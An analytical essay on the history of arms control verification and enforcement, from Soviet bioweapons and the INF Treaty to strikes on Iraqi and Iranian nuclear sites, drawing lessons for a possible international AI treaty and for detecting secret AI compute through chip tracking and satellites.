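Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a large Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, when the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the West learned the full scale of the Soviet programme only from defectors, in 1989 and 1992. How long it took to detect the violation therefore depended on when an insider decided to leave.

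The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in March 1990. Their leaders and diplomats raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied it. His officers were also lying to him, and he was losing control of the country.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to British and American visitors, but its negotiators then blocked agreement on the details until the talks stopped in 1996. Western governments had more success when they helped pay to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work. In return they gained access and could confirm that the work was legitimate. Three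 military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and the US government still questioned whether Russia was complying.

#### Did fear cause the cheating?

This case looks like a clear example of premise 4, in which a government cheats because it suspects that its rival is cheating. The United States had given Soviet leaders a reason for suspicion. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was continuing its biological weapons work in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of the year, a few months before the Soviet decision.

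Historians disagree about the deception's effect, and Leitenberg's own accounts differ somewhat. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, thought the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and the Central Committee documents he had seen never mentioned the deception. Soviet intelligence also never found an American site where the supposed work was going on.

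The two views could both be true if false reports enlarged one part of a programme that leaders had already chosen for other reasons. The omission from the documents proves little, because they date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision. Zilinskas notes that the records from the time of the decision remain secret.

Zilinskas gives another explanation. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and scientists who wanted to work on genetic engineering "played the military card" to get money and permission for it. A small group of scientists, generals and arms industry officials then kept the programme going. Pressure for secret work can therefore come from the people who would do it, even if leaders aren't especially afraid of a rival. Makers of secret AI systems might lobby their governments in the same way.

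Soviet leaders also had little to lose by breaking the treaty. The United States had given up biological weapons for its own reasons before the treaty existed, and had no wish to build them again. It therefore could not credibly threaten the usual penalty in the repeated game, which is a return to the arms race. Other members could protest or penalize the Soviet Union outside the treaty, but only if they found out about the violation.

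### What satellites could see

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about defences against ballistic missiles. In the letter, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*, Johnson wrote that if the Soviet Union built such defences, he would face pressure to build more missiles to overcome them, and Kosygin would then feel obliged to respond. Both countries would have incurred "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security" of their peoples. Johnson was describing a prisoner's dilemma and suggesting that they avoid it together.

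The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1972 with two agreements. One froze the number of missile launchers. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences to two small areas in each country, later reduced to one. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites used to check for violations, and not to hide things from them. Similar talks in 1964 had failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which could count missile silos without on-site inspections.

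Satellites also revealed the main violation. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, but the Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The United States spotted it in 1983, before it was working. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take it down. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that many Americans had wanted to withdraw from existing treaties over such cheating, but the two governments kept the ABM Treaty and negotiated new treaties while the dispute continued.

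David Trachtenberg, a former US defence official, thinks these treaties did more harm than good. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of large missiles able to strike military targets came after it signed the ABM Treaty. American officials had expected the reverse. But much of this build-up was legal. The launcher freeze didn't limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile. They largely kept the limits they had accepted and competed on what those limits didn't cover. Under a treaty that limited only the size of AI training runs, governments might similarly invest in getting more from smaller ones.

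The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia was complying at the time. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements while the United States has tended to leave them. This complicates Dodge and Hochberg's claim that the rule of law would hold the United States to an AI treaty, since a government can legally withdraw from a treaty.

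### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required much more. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to build any again. Satellites alone couldn't verify this, because the missiles were small and crews could move their launchers at night.

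In the first round of talks, the Americans had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet side refused, and American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit factories working on stealth aircraft and radar.

When talks resumed, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant. They designed a sensor for its exit that could detect missiles of the banned type without revealing the technical details of others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans decided they would learn enough. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that a government can at first overestimate how much inspectors would reveal.

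By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspections continued until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence.

Russia developed a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and by 2017 American officials said Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied that the missile's range was illegal. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks later.

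The Americans detected this violation without inspectors and could respond in kind, but neither fact deterred Russia. Perkovich suggests that Moscow may have felt the treaty had come to favour the other side. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries near Russia were building such missiles while Russia could not. A government that no longer values a treaty has little to fear from its end, and if it cheats instead of withdrawing, its rival may stay bound for a few more years. The United States stayed in the treaty for about five years after accusing Russia of violating it.

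### New START and Ukraine

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two sides exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Both met the limits by the deadline in 2018. They stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty but said it would stay within the limits. The United States then stopped sharing its data.

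New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Putin had offered the previous September to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump instead called for a new and better treaty, and Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the Americans did. Such restraint works as a repeated game without a treaty, in which each side holds back as long as the other does. It is harder to sustain without inspections or shared data, because each side has to judge the other's compliance from satellites and spies.

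In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. In exchange, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, which it had never been able to launch on its own. None of the three promised to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Western governments responded with sanctions on Russia and weapons for Ukraine. Ukraine had already kept its side of the bargain and could not get the nuclear weapons back. An AI treaty that required a weaker state to hand over its chips in return for a promise would put that state in much the same position.

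### Force or renewed competition?

| Agreement | What rivals could see | Gain from cheating | Response available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Large warships under construction | Small, as ships took years to build | Build more ships | Mostly kept for over a decade, then Japan left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very little before 1989 | Limited, but rivals had no such weapons | Protest, as rivals did not want the weapons back | Soviet Union broke it from the start |
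| SALT I agreements | Silos and radars, from space | Small | Build more missiles or defences | Mostly kept, with one major violation reversed |
| INF Treaty | Missiles and a factory until 2001, then less | Small at first, larger for Russia later | Deploy the same missiles | Kept for about two decades, then broken |
| New START | Bases and data until 2020–23, then less | Small | Deploy more warheads | Limits met by 2018, checks lapsed, then it expired |

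Threats of force explain little of this record. None of the agreements in the table gave its members a right to attack a violator. Nuclear weapons deterred the United States and the Soviet Union from war with each other, but neither country could credibly threaten nuclear war over a radar in Siberia. The victors at Versailles had troops in Germany, and Germany still cheated. Military strength mattered mainly because a strong state had the means to resume the arms race.

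Egel and Vaynman say that the basic punishment for breaking an arms treaty is that the other side stops complying too, usually by withdrawing. The treaties that held fit this account. Johnson's letter was about this threat, and American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's in 1922, so Japan had reason to accept the smaller share. The threat was missing from the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke at once. The account also helps explain why Japan in the 1930s and the United States in 2002 abandoned their treaties, since both had decided that they would do better without the limits.

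This explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards, however, and there are few cases to test it on. How easily rivals could see cheating explains most of the table equally well, because the treaty on which cheating was hardest to see was also the one on which rivals had no good response to it. The INF Treaty helps to separate the two explanations. The Americans detected Russia's violation and could respond, yet Russia went ahead, probably because it no longer minded the response. Good intelligence is not enough to sustain a treaty if the violator is willing to enter an arms race.

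Trachtenberg argues more simply that treaties survive between countries that have no reason to fight, and he cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. China and Russia, he says, want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. SALT I partly supports him, because it required few sacrifices. The INF Treaty is harder for him to explain, because it eliminated weapons that both sides had recently deployed against each other in Europe. Egel and Vaynman reply that states don't need to trust each other or share aims, as long as each believes that the other sees some benefit in the deal.

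Leaders also have to believe the race would be harmful. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks today's leaders mostly don't. Their predecessors accepted the danger of nuclear war only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and nothing comparable has happened since. The threat to resume an AI race would likewise do little to deter a government that expected to win.

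The threat also works only if rivals have time to respond. They could answer a new battleship or missile after discovering it, because neither would put its owner permanently ahead. None of the treaties that held covered a weapon that was expected to give its owner a permanent lead. The closest case is the atomic bomb in 1946, and the great powers failed to reach an agreement about it. But the United States' four-year monopoly on the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

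## Strikes and sanctions against forbidden weapons programmes

The United States caught Russia breaking the INF Treaty but had no response that Russia feared. The American strategist Fred Iklé had warned of this problem in January 1961, in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government planning to cheat would also consider how its rivals would react if they found out. If it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction, even a very good inspection system wouldn't deter it.

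Iklé had examined the possible reactions to a violation a year earlier in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop them if they interfered with policies it cared about more.

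Iklé thought non-military measures would fail unless the injured state also rearmed. If it only restored the military position that would have existed without the treaty, the cheat would gain if undetected and, if caught, be no worse off than if it had never signed. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured state had to be ready to go further, spending more on defence and accepting a more dangerous competition. In the repeated game, restoring the old position corresponds to ending the deal, and the extra effort corresponds to the penalty c.

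Against weaker countries, powerful states can cut off trade or bomb the forbidden plants as well as rearm. But in a treaty with many members, most may not feel injured by a violation. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme and East Asian states did little about Iraq's. Enforcement therefore depended on a few interested governments, above all the United States, whose allies often doubted its evidence. Roberts added that some of these allies probably found it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

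### The raid on Osirak

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may build civilian reactors, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and in 1975 France agreed to sell it a research reactor, known as Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had begun operating, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in less than two minutes.

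In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Reiter argues that the raid did not prove that a small strike could stop a nuclear programme, although many American and Israeli officials came to believe it did. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraqi scientists estimated that it could produce about 2 kilograms a year, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, while even the most compact bomb needs about 5. To divert enough for one weapon, workers would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there constantly, IAEA inspectors would have visited regularly, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

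After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that IAEA inspectors could keep confirming the reactor's destruction while the weapons work continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants.

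Reiter thinks the best defence of the raid is Jeremy Tamsett's. With the reactor gone, Iraq had to switch from making plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved very difficult, and by the Gulf War of 1991 it still had no bomb. Reiter replies that Iraq wouldn't have had one by then anyway, because its scientists hadn't solved several weapon design problems. By August 1990 they had a working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

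Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used newer Iraqi sources and reached a position between the two. She concludes that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but also forced it onto a slower technical route. Reiter dates the start earlier, reporting that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several people who knew him have accused of exaggerating or lying.

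Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the work continued in secret, whether Israel created the weapons programme or only enlarged it. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* presents the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful military operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. But the Iraqis took years to get close to a bomb by the new route, and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to the war that stopped them. A delay can therefore be valuable even if the attacker hasn't planned how to use it.

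### Iraq's missing weapons

During the Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear plants. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some escaped damage, partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. After the war, the UN Security Council kept sanctions on Iraq and sent in inspectors to dismantle its nuclear, biological and chemical programmes.

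Iraq hid parts of these programmes for years. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors discovered them only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But by 1996 Iraq had suspended all of this work. Saddam planned to start again once the sanctions ended, which suggests that the sanctions were restraining him. Outside pressure therefore stopped Iraq's weapons programmes even though its government still wanted the weapons.

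The United States didn't believe that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, because Iraq went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to the trade-off between transparency and security. The United States was supporting coup plots against Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Most of the obstruction took place at these sites, and Saddam and his officials discuss on captured recordings whether letting inspectors in would endanger the regime.

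Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In 2002 their intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence that Iraq was still working on such weapons, but this didn't reassure them because Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman think inspectors stationed at every suspicious site could have satisfied the United States, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. Their argument assumes that American leaders mainly wanted to disarm Iraq. If they also wanted to remove Saddam even if he disarmed, he had less reason to comply. A threat deters a state from breaking the rules only if the state expects to avoid punishment by keeping them. Plots to overthrow Saddam weakened that expectation and made the inspections more dangerous to him.

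### North Korea's twenty-one years

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't allow full inspections until 1992. The IAEA soon found irregularities in North Korea's declarations and asked for special inspections. In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, but the dispute worsened, and in 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon.

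William Perry, the US defence secretary, later said that his government was "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme. North Korea had not tested a bomb, but its artillery could reach Seoul. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck as saying that after a raid like the one on Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south". Fuhrmann lists the expected military losses among the reasons the United States held back.

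In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons material. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important part in bringing North Korea to the decisions the United States wanted. North Korea had received an offer as well as a threat, so his account can't show whether sanctions would have worked alone.

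The Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Critics of an AI treaty cite North Korea as proof that a treaty restrains only the states that didn't much want the weapon. Defenders reply that North Korea's government, though very determined and secretive, took 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to test a bomb. North Korea did eventually break its promise, so by the strong version's standard the critics are right about this case, but a treaty that fails to stop a state can still slow it down.

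North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty wasn't responsible for all of that delay, because North Korea needed some of the time to build its plants and train its scientists. The 1994 freeze on its plutonium programme accounts for about eight of the years, and it resulted from a separate bargain with the United States. But the IAEA had found irregularities in North Korea's plutonium declaration through inspections under the treaty, and without that discovery there might have been no crisis in 1994 and no freeze.

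Even an eight-year delay would matter a great deal for AI if researchers used it to learn how to build advanced systems safely. But North Korea's reactor was a large building that satellites could watch, and inspectors stayed there to check the freeze. A treaty could slow a secret AI project in the same way only if the project were about as easy to find.

### The power that left first

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that a bomb needs, and the IAEA could monitor its plants closely. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

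Under an unusual clause in the 2015 agreement, UN sanctions would return 30 days after another party reported a serious breach by Iran, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends on the Council couldn't block the sanctions by themselves. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto from the punishment of nuclear violations in 1946. The 2015 negotiators kept it, but set up the vote so that a veto would restore sanctions rather than prevent them.

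President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it didn't cover Iran's missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and its director general confirmed this the day after the withdrawal. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the remaining parties couldn't deliver the benefits they had promised.

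The United States, the strongest enforcing power, broke off the deal while Iran was complying. Iran's only way to penalise the United States was to stop complying too. It waited about a year before exceeding the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60% and reduced the inspectors' access. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, argues that no civilian need could explain the stockpile that followed. That may be right, but the stockpile doesn't show what Iran would have done if the United States had kept to the deal.

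Any state entering an AI treaty would have to consider that the states enforcing it might abandon it. The usual account of enforcement assumes that these states want the treaty to survive and that only the weaker parties are tempted to leave. A government might reasonably refuse to give up its chips if the reward depended on who won the next American election. It would be safer if it received the reward in stages or kept the means to restart its own programme.

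In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the penalty clause, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China rejected the move, and Iran maintains that the whole arrangement has lapsed. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran told the UN that the resolution containing the agreement had expired on 18 October 2025. The clause bypassed the veto, but it couldn't make Russia and China enforce sanctions that they considered unlawful. Acheson and Lippmann had made much the same objection to Baruch.

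### Bombing sites under inspection

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to an IAEA yardstick that Radio Farda reported in November 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June.

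Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the visit never took place. The strikes lasted until the 24th, and on the 22nd the United States attacked Iran's three main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Trump said the attack had completely destroyed the programme.

*Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the IAEA's chronology of what followed. The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, after UN sanctions returned.

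Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026 according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By mid-November, the only facility inspectors had seen that autumn was the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The IAEA said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though it had no proof of this.

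Inspectors still don't know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels there. Satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels, where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60%, but can't show what is inside. Before the strikes, outsiders knew roughly how much of this uranium Iran had and where it was. Afterwards, Iran had fewer working plants, but outsiders knew much less about what remained.

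Iran's stated reason for keeping inspectors out resembles Iraq's. According to the Iranian news agency ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, Iran fears that the United States would use inspectors' findings to choose targets, and it wants guarantees against further attacks. Its atomic energy chief has said that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before it can demand inspections. The United States and its European allies reply that nothing technical prevents a visit and that the IAEA has been unable to track the stockpile for a year and a half.

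Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence that it is hiding a weapon, because a government with nothing to hide might refuse too. The Jewish Press argues that such a government has every reason to let inspectors in, but Iraq obstructed them before 2003 although it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. After an attack, an innocent explanation for refusing becomes more believable, and inspections become harder to arrange.

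Iran broke its inspection duties both before and after the bombing, so the strikes didn't create the whole problem. They may also have set its enrichment back by years. Nobody outside Iran can measure that delay while Iran keeps the IAEA out, and this uncertainty may make a government feel it has to strike again.

### States that disarmed

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. American and British experts removed its nuclear equipment, and Western governments lifted their sanctions. In 2011 Libyans rebelled against their ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and NATO aircraft attacked his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October.

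During the 2011 bombing of Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had tricked Libya into disarming in order to attack it. This claim leaves out the rebellion, which began inside Libya for reasons unrelated to the 2003 disarmament deal. Libya had also been far from building a bomb and might not have had one by 2011 even if it had kept its programme. But a government deciding whether to disarm may still notice that Gaddafi kept the deal and that it didn't protect him.

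A state can disarm without being attacked afterwards, as South Africa did when it dismantled six nuclear weapons around 1990, though it was ending its conflicts with its neighbours at the time. The danger is greatest for a state that disarms while a stronger power still wants to change its government. Such a state has the least reason to trust promises of future restraint, as Fearon's reasoning would predict.

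Governments under pressure have nevertheless sought such bargains. According to International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq, Iran and Libya all approached the United States with offers to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations. She thought strikes could reduce the scope for such talks. In November 2026, Iran's foreign minister said that giving up the country's enriched uranium was a "red line".

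### When strikes worked

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had very different results. The table compares Iraq and Iran with two other cases, the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's wartime research and a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

| Target | What the attackers faced | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | One plant that they thought essential | Months of lost production, then a sunk shipment | Germany never built a bomb |
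| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor, not yet running | Reactor destroyed | A larger secret programme on a slower route |
| Iraq, 1991 | Many sites, some unknown | Heavy damage to some known sites | Inspectors and sanctions stopped the work |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, not yet running | Reactor heavily damaged | Syria cleared the site |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Many sites and a trained workforce | Main enrichment sites damaged | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |

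Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, used a dataset of every attack on nuclear plants since 1941 and found that only some had slowed the target's nuclear programme. They argue that the attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did so because both countries had concentrated their work in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. France, for example, refused to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor after the raid. In 1991, by contrast, the United States didn't know where all of Iraq's plants were.

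Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that an attack on Iran would achieve less, because Iran had many sites, might have secret ones and had scientists who could rebuild. The missing plant at Isfahan supports their point about secret sites. They also thought an attack fairly unlikely, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran. But Israel and Iran exchanged missile strikes in 2024, and the larger attack came a year later.

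Braut-Hegghammer makes a related argument about timing in a policy brief. After a strike, a state that has barely started may decide that a bomb is not worth pursuing, while one that has already mastered the technology can rebuild more quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. She warned that an attack on Iran could therefore hasten an Iranian bomb. It is too soon to say whether she was right, and there are too few cases to treat her argument as more than a plausible hypothesis.

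The same conditions would matter for AI. A forbidden project in one huge data centre that relied on imported chips would resemble Syria's reactor. One spread across several hidden sites and running on stockpiled chips would be more like Iran's programme today. A strike would also leave intact the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the software that the attackers had not found.

The raids themselves did little harm compared with what sometimes followed. The raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, and Israel lost no aircrew. But the attempt to disarm Iraq led to more than a decade of sanctions and strikes and then an invasion, and the strikes on Iran in 2025 came less than a year before another war. In both countries the enforcers also lost much of their ability to learn what the government was doing.

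Sanctions are harder to assess because governments usually impose them on states that the threat of sanctions has already failed to deter, so the visible cases make sanctions look less effective than they are. Iraq seems to have suspended its weapons work largely to escape them. North Korea built its bomb despite them, and Iran expanded its programme under sanctions the United States restored in 2018. These results fit Iklé's distinction between cautious and adventurous violators, but a government is easy to classify once the outcome is known.

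### Targets that could hit back

Governments have planned more of these attacks than they have carried out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann attributes India's restraint partly to fear of international condemnation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, and the Americans declined.

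*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, uses cases from 1941 to 2000 to test what leads governments to attack another state's nuclear programme or seriously consider it. Their decisions depended more on whether they expected the other state to use its weapons or behave aggressively once it had them than on fear of retaliation or condemnation, which did not generally deter them. Governments that expected such behaviour would accept substantial harm to themselves to stop the programme. This counts against premise 5 as a general claim, since governments will sometimes accept such harm to enforce a ban when they believe their survival is at stake.

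However, none of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy considered using Taiwanese saboteurs or even tactical nuclear weapons to stop China from getting the bomb. The United States decided against an attack, partly because of the military burden, and China tested its first weapon in 1964. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear plants during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not attack either. The nearest exception is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles at Israel's main nuclear plant during the 1991 war. The missiles missed, and Israel had nuclear weapons but was not a great power.

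No government has ever bombed the weapons plants of a nuclear-armed great power to enforce a ban. Members of an AI treaty would have precedents, with mixed results, for threatening to destroy a forbidden data centre in a small country without nuclear weapons, but none for threatening one in the United States or China.

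## Could secret AI development be detected?

Governments cannot threaten a forbidden data centre unless they know it exists. Premise 3 in the case against an AI treaty is that secret work could go undetected for long enough to matter. Whether it could depends mostly on how large the work has to be, because a project that fills a warehouse with chips leaves many more traces than one that fits in a shipping container.

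Researchers usually measure the size of such projects in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 draws about as much power as an average home, according to the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts.

### What a hidden project would need

| Ingredient | What might give it away |
|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, sales records, informers among smugglers |
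| Power | A large load that hardly varies between day and night |
| Cooling | Towers or chillers that satellites can see |
| Staff | Leaks, defections, suspicious hiring |
| Data and software | Spies or hackers, since files take up almost no space |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors should track computing rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which are too easy to hide. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declares is what the state claims, and they must find any computing it hasn't declared. A rational cheat would either misreport its declared computing or hide some, whichever inspectors were less likely to detect, so a treaty's chance of catching it is roughly the lower of the two chances of detection.

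### Counting chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Aaron Scher of MIRI guessed in his talk that about three factories produce nearly all the processors for AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip as it left and later check where a random sample had gone. If tracking broke down, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today.

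The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch could attribute 1.1 million only to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain, though nobody has shown that any one owner holds that many. Epoch knows less about where the chips are than about who owns them. It has located the data centres that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

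Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips despite American export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A single buyer with 140,000 chips could have built a very large cluster. The wide range is also a bad sign for detection, because outsiders did not know the scale of the trade to within a factor of ten.

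Chip tracking could work better under a treaty than under export controls, however. Export controls rely heavily on sellers' paperwork, and the Chinese government has no reason to help the United States enforce them. A treaty could give each chip a registered location and let inspectors check that it is there. China would have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories as well as its data centres. The best opportunity to cheat would be the first declaration of existing stocks, because a government that left out 50,000 chips would not need to smuggle any later.

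### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the cooling equipment makes them recognisable. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of tall cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits entirely inside a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

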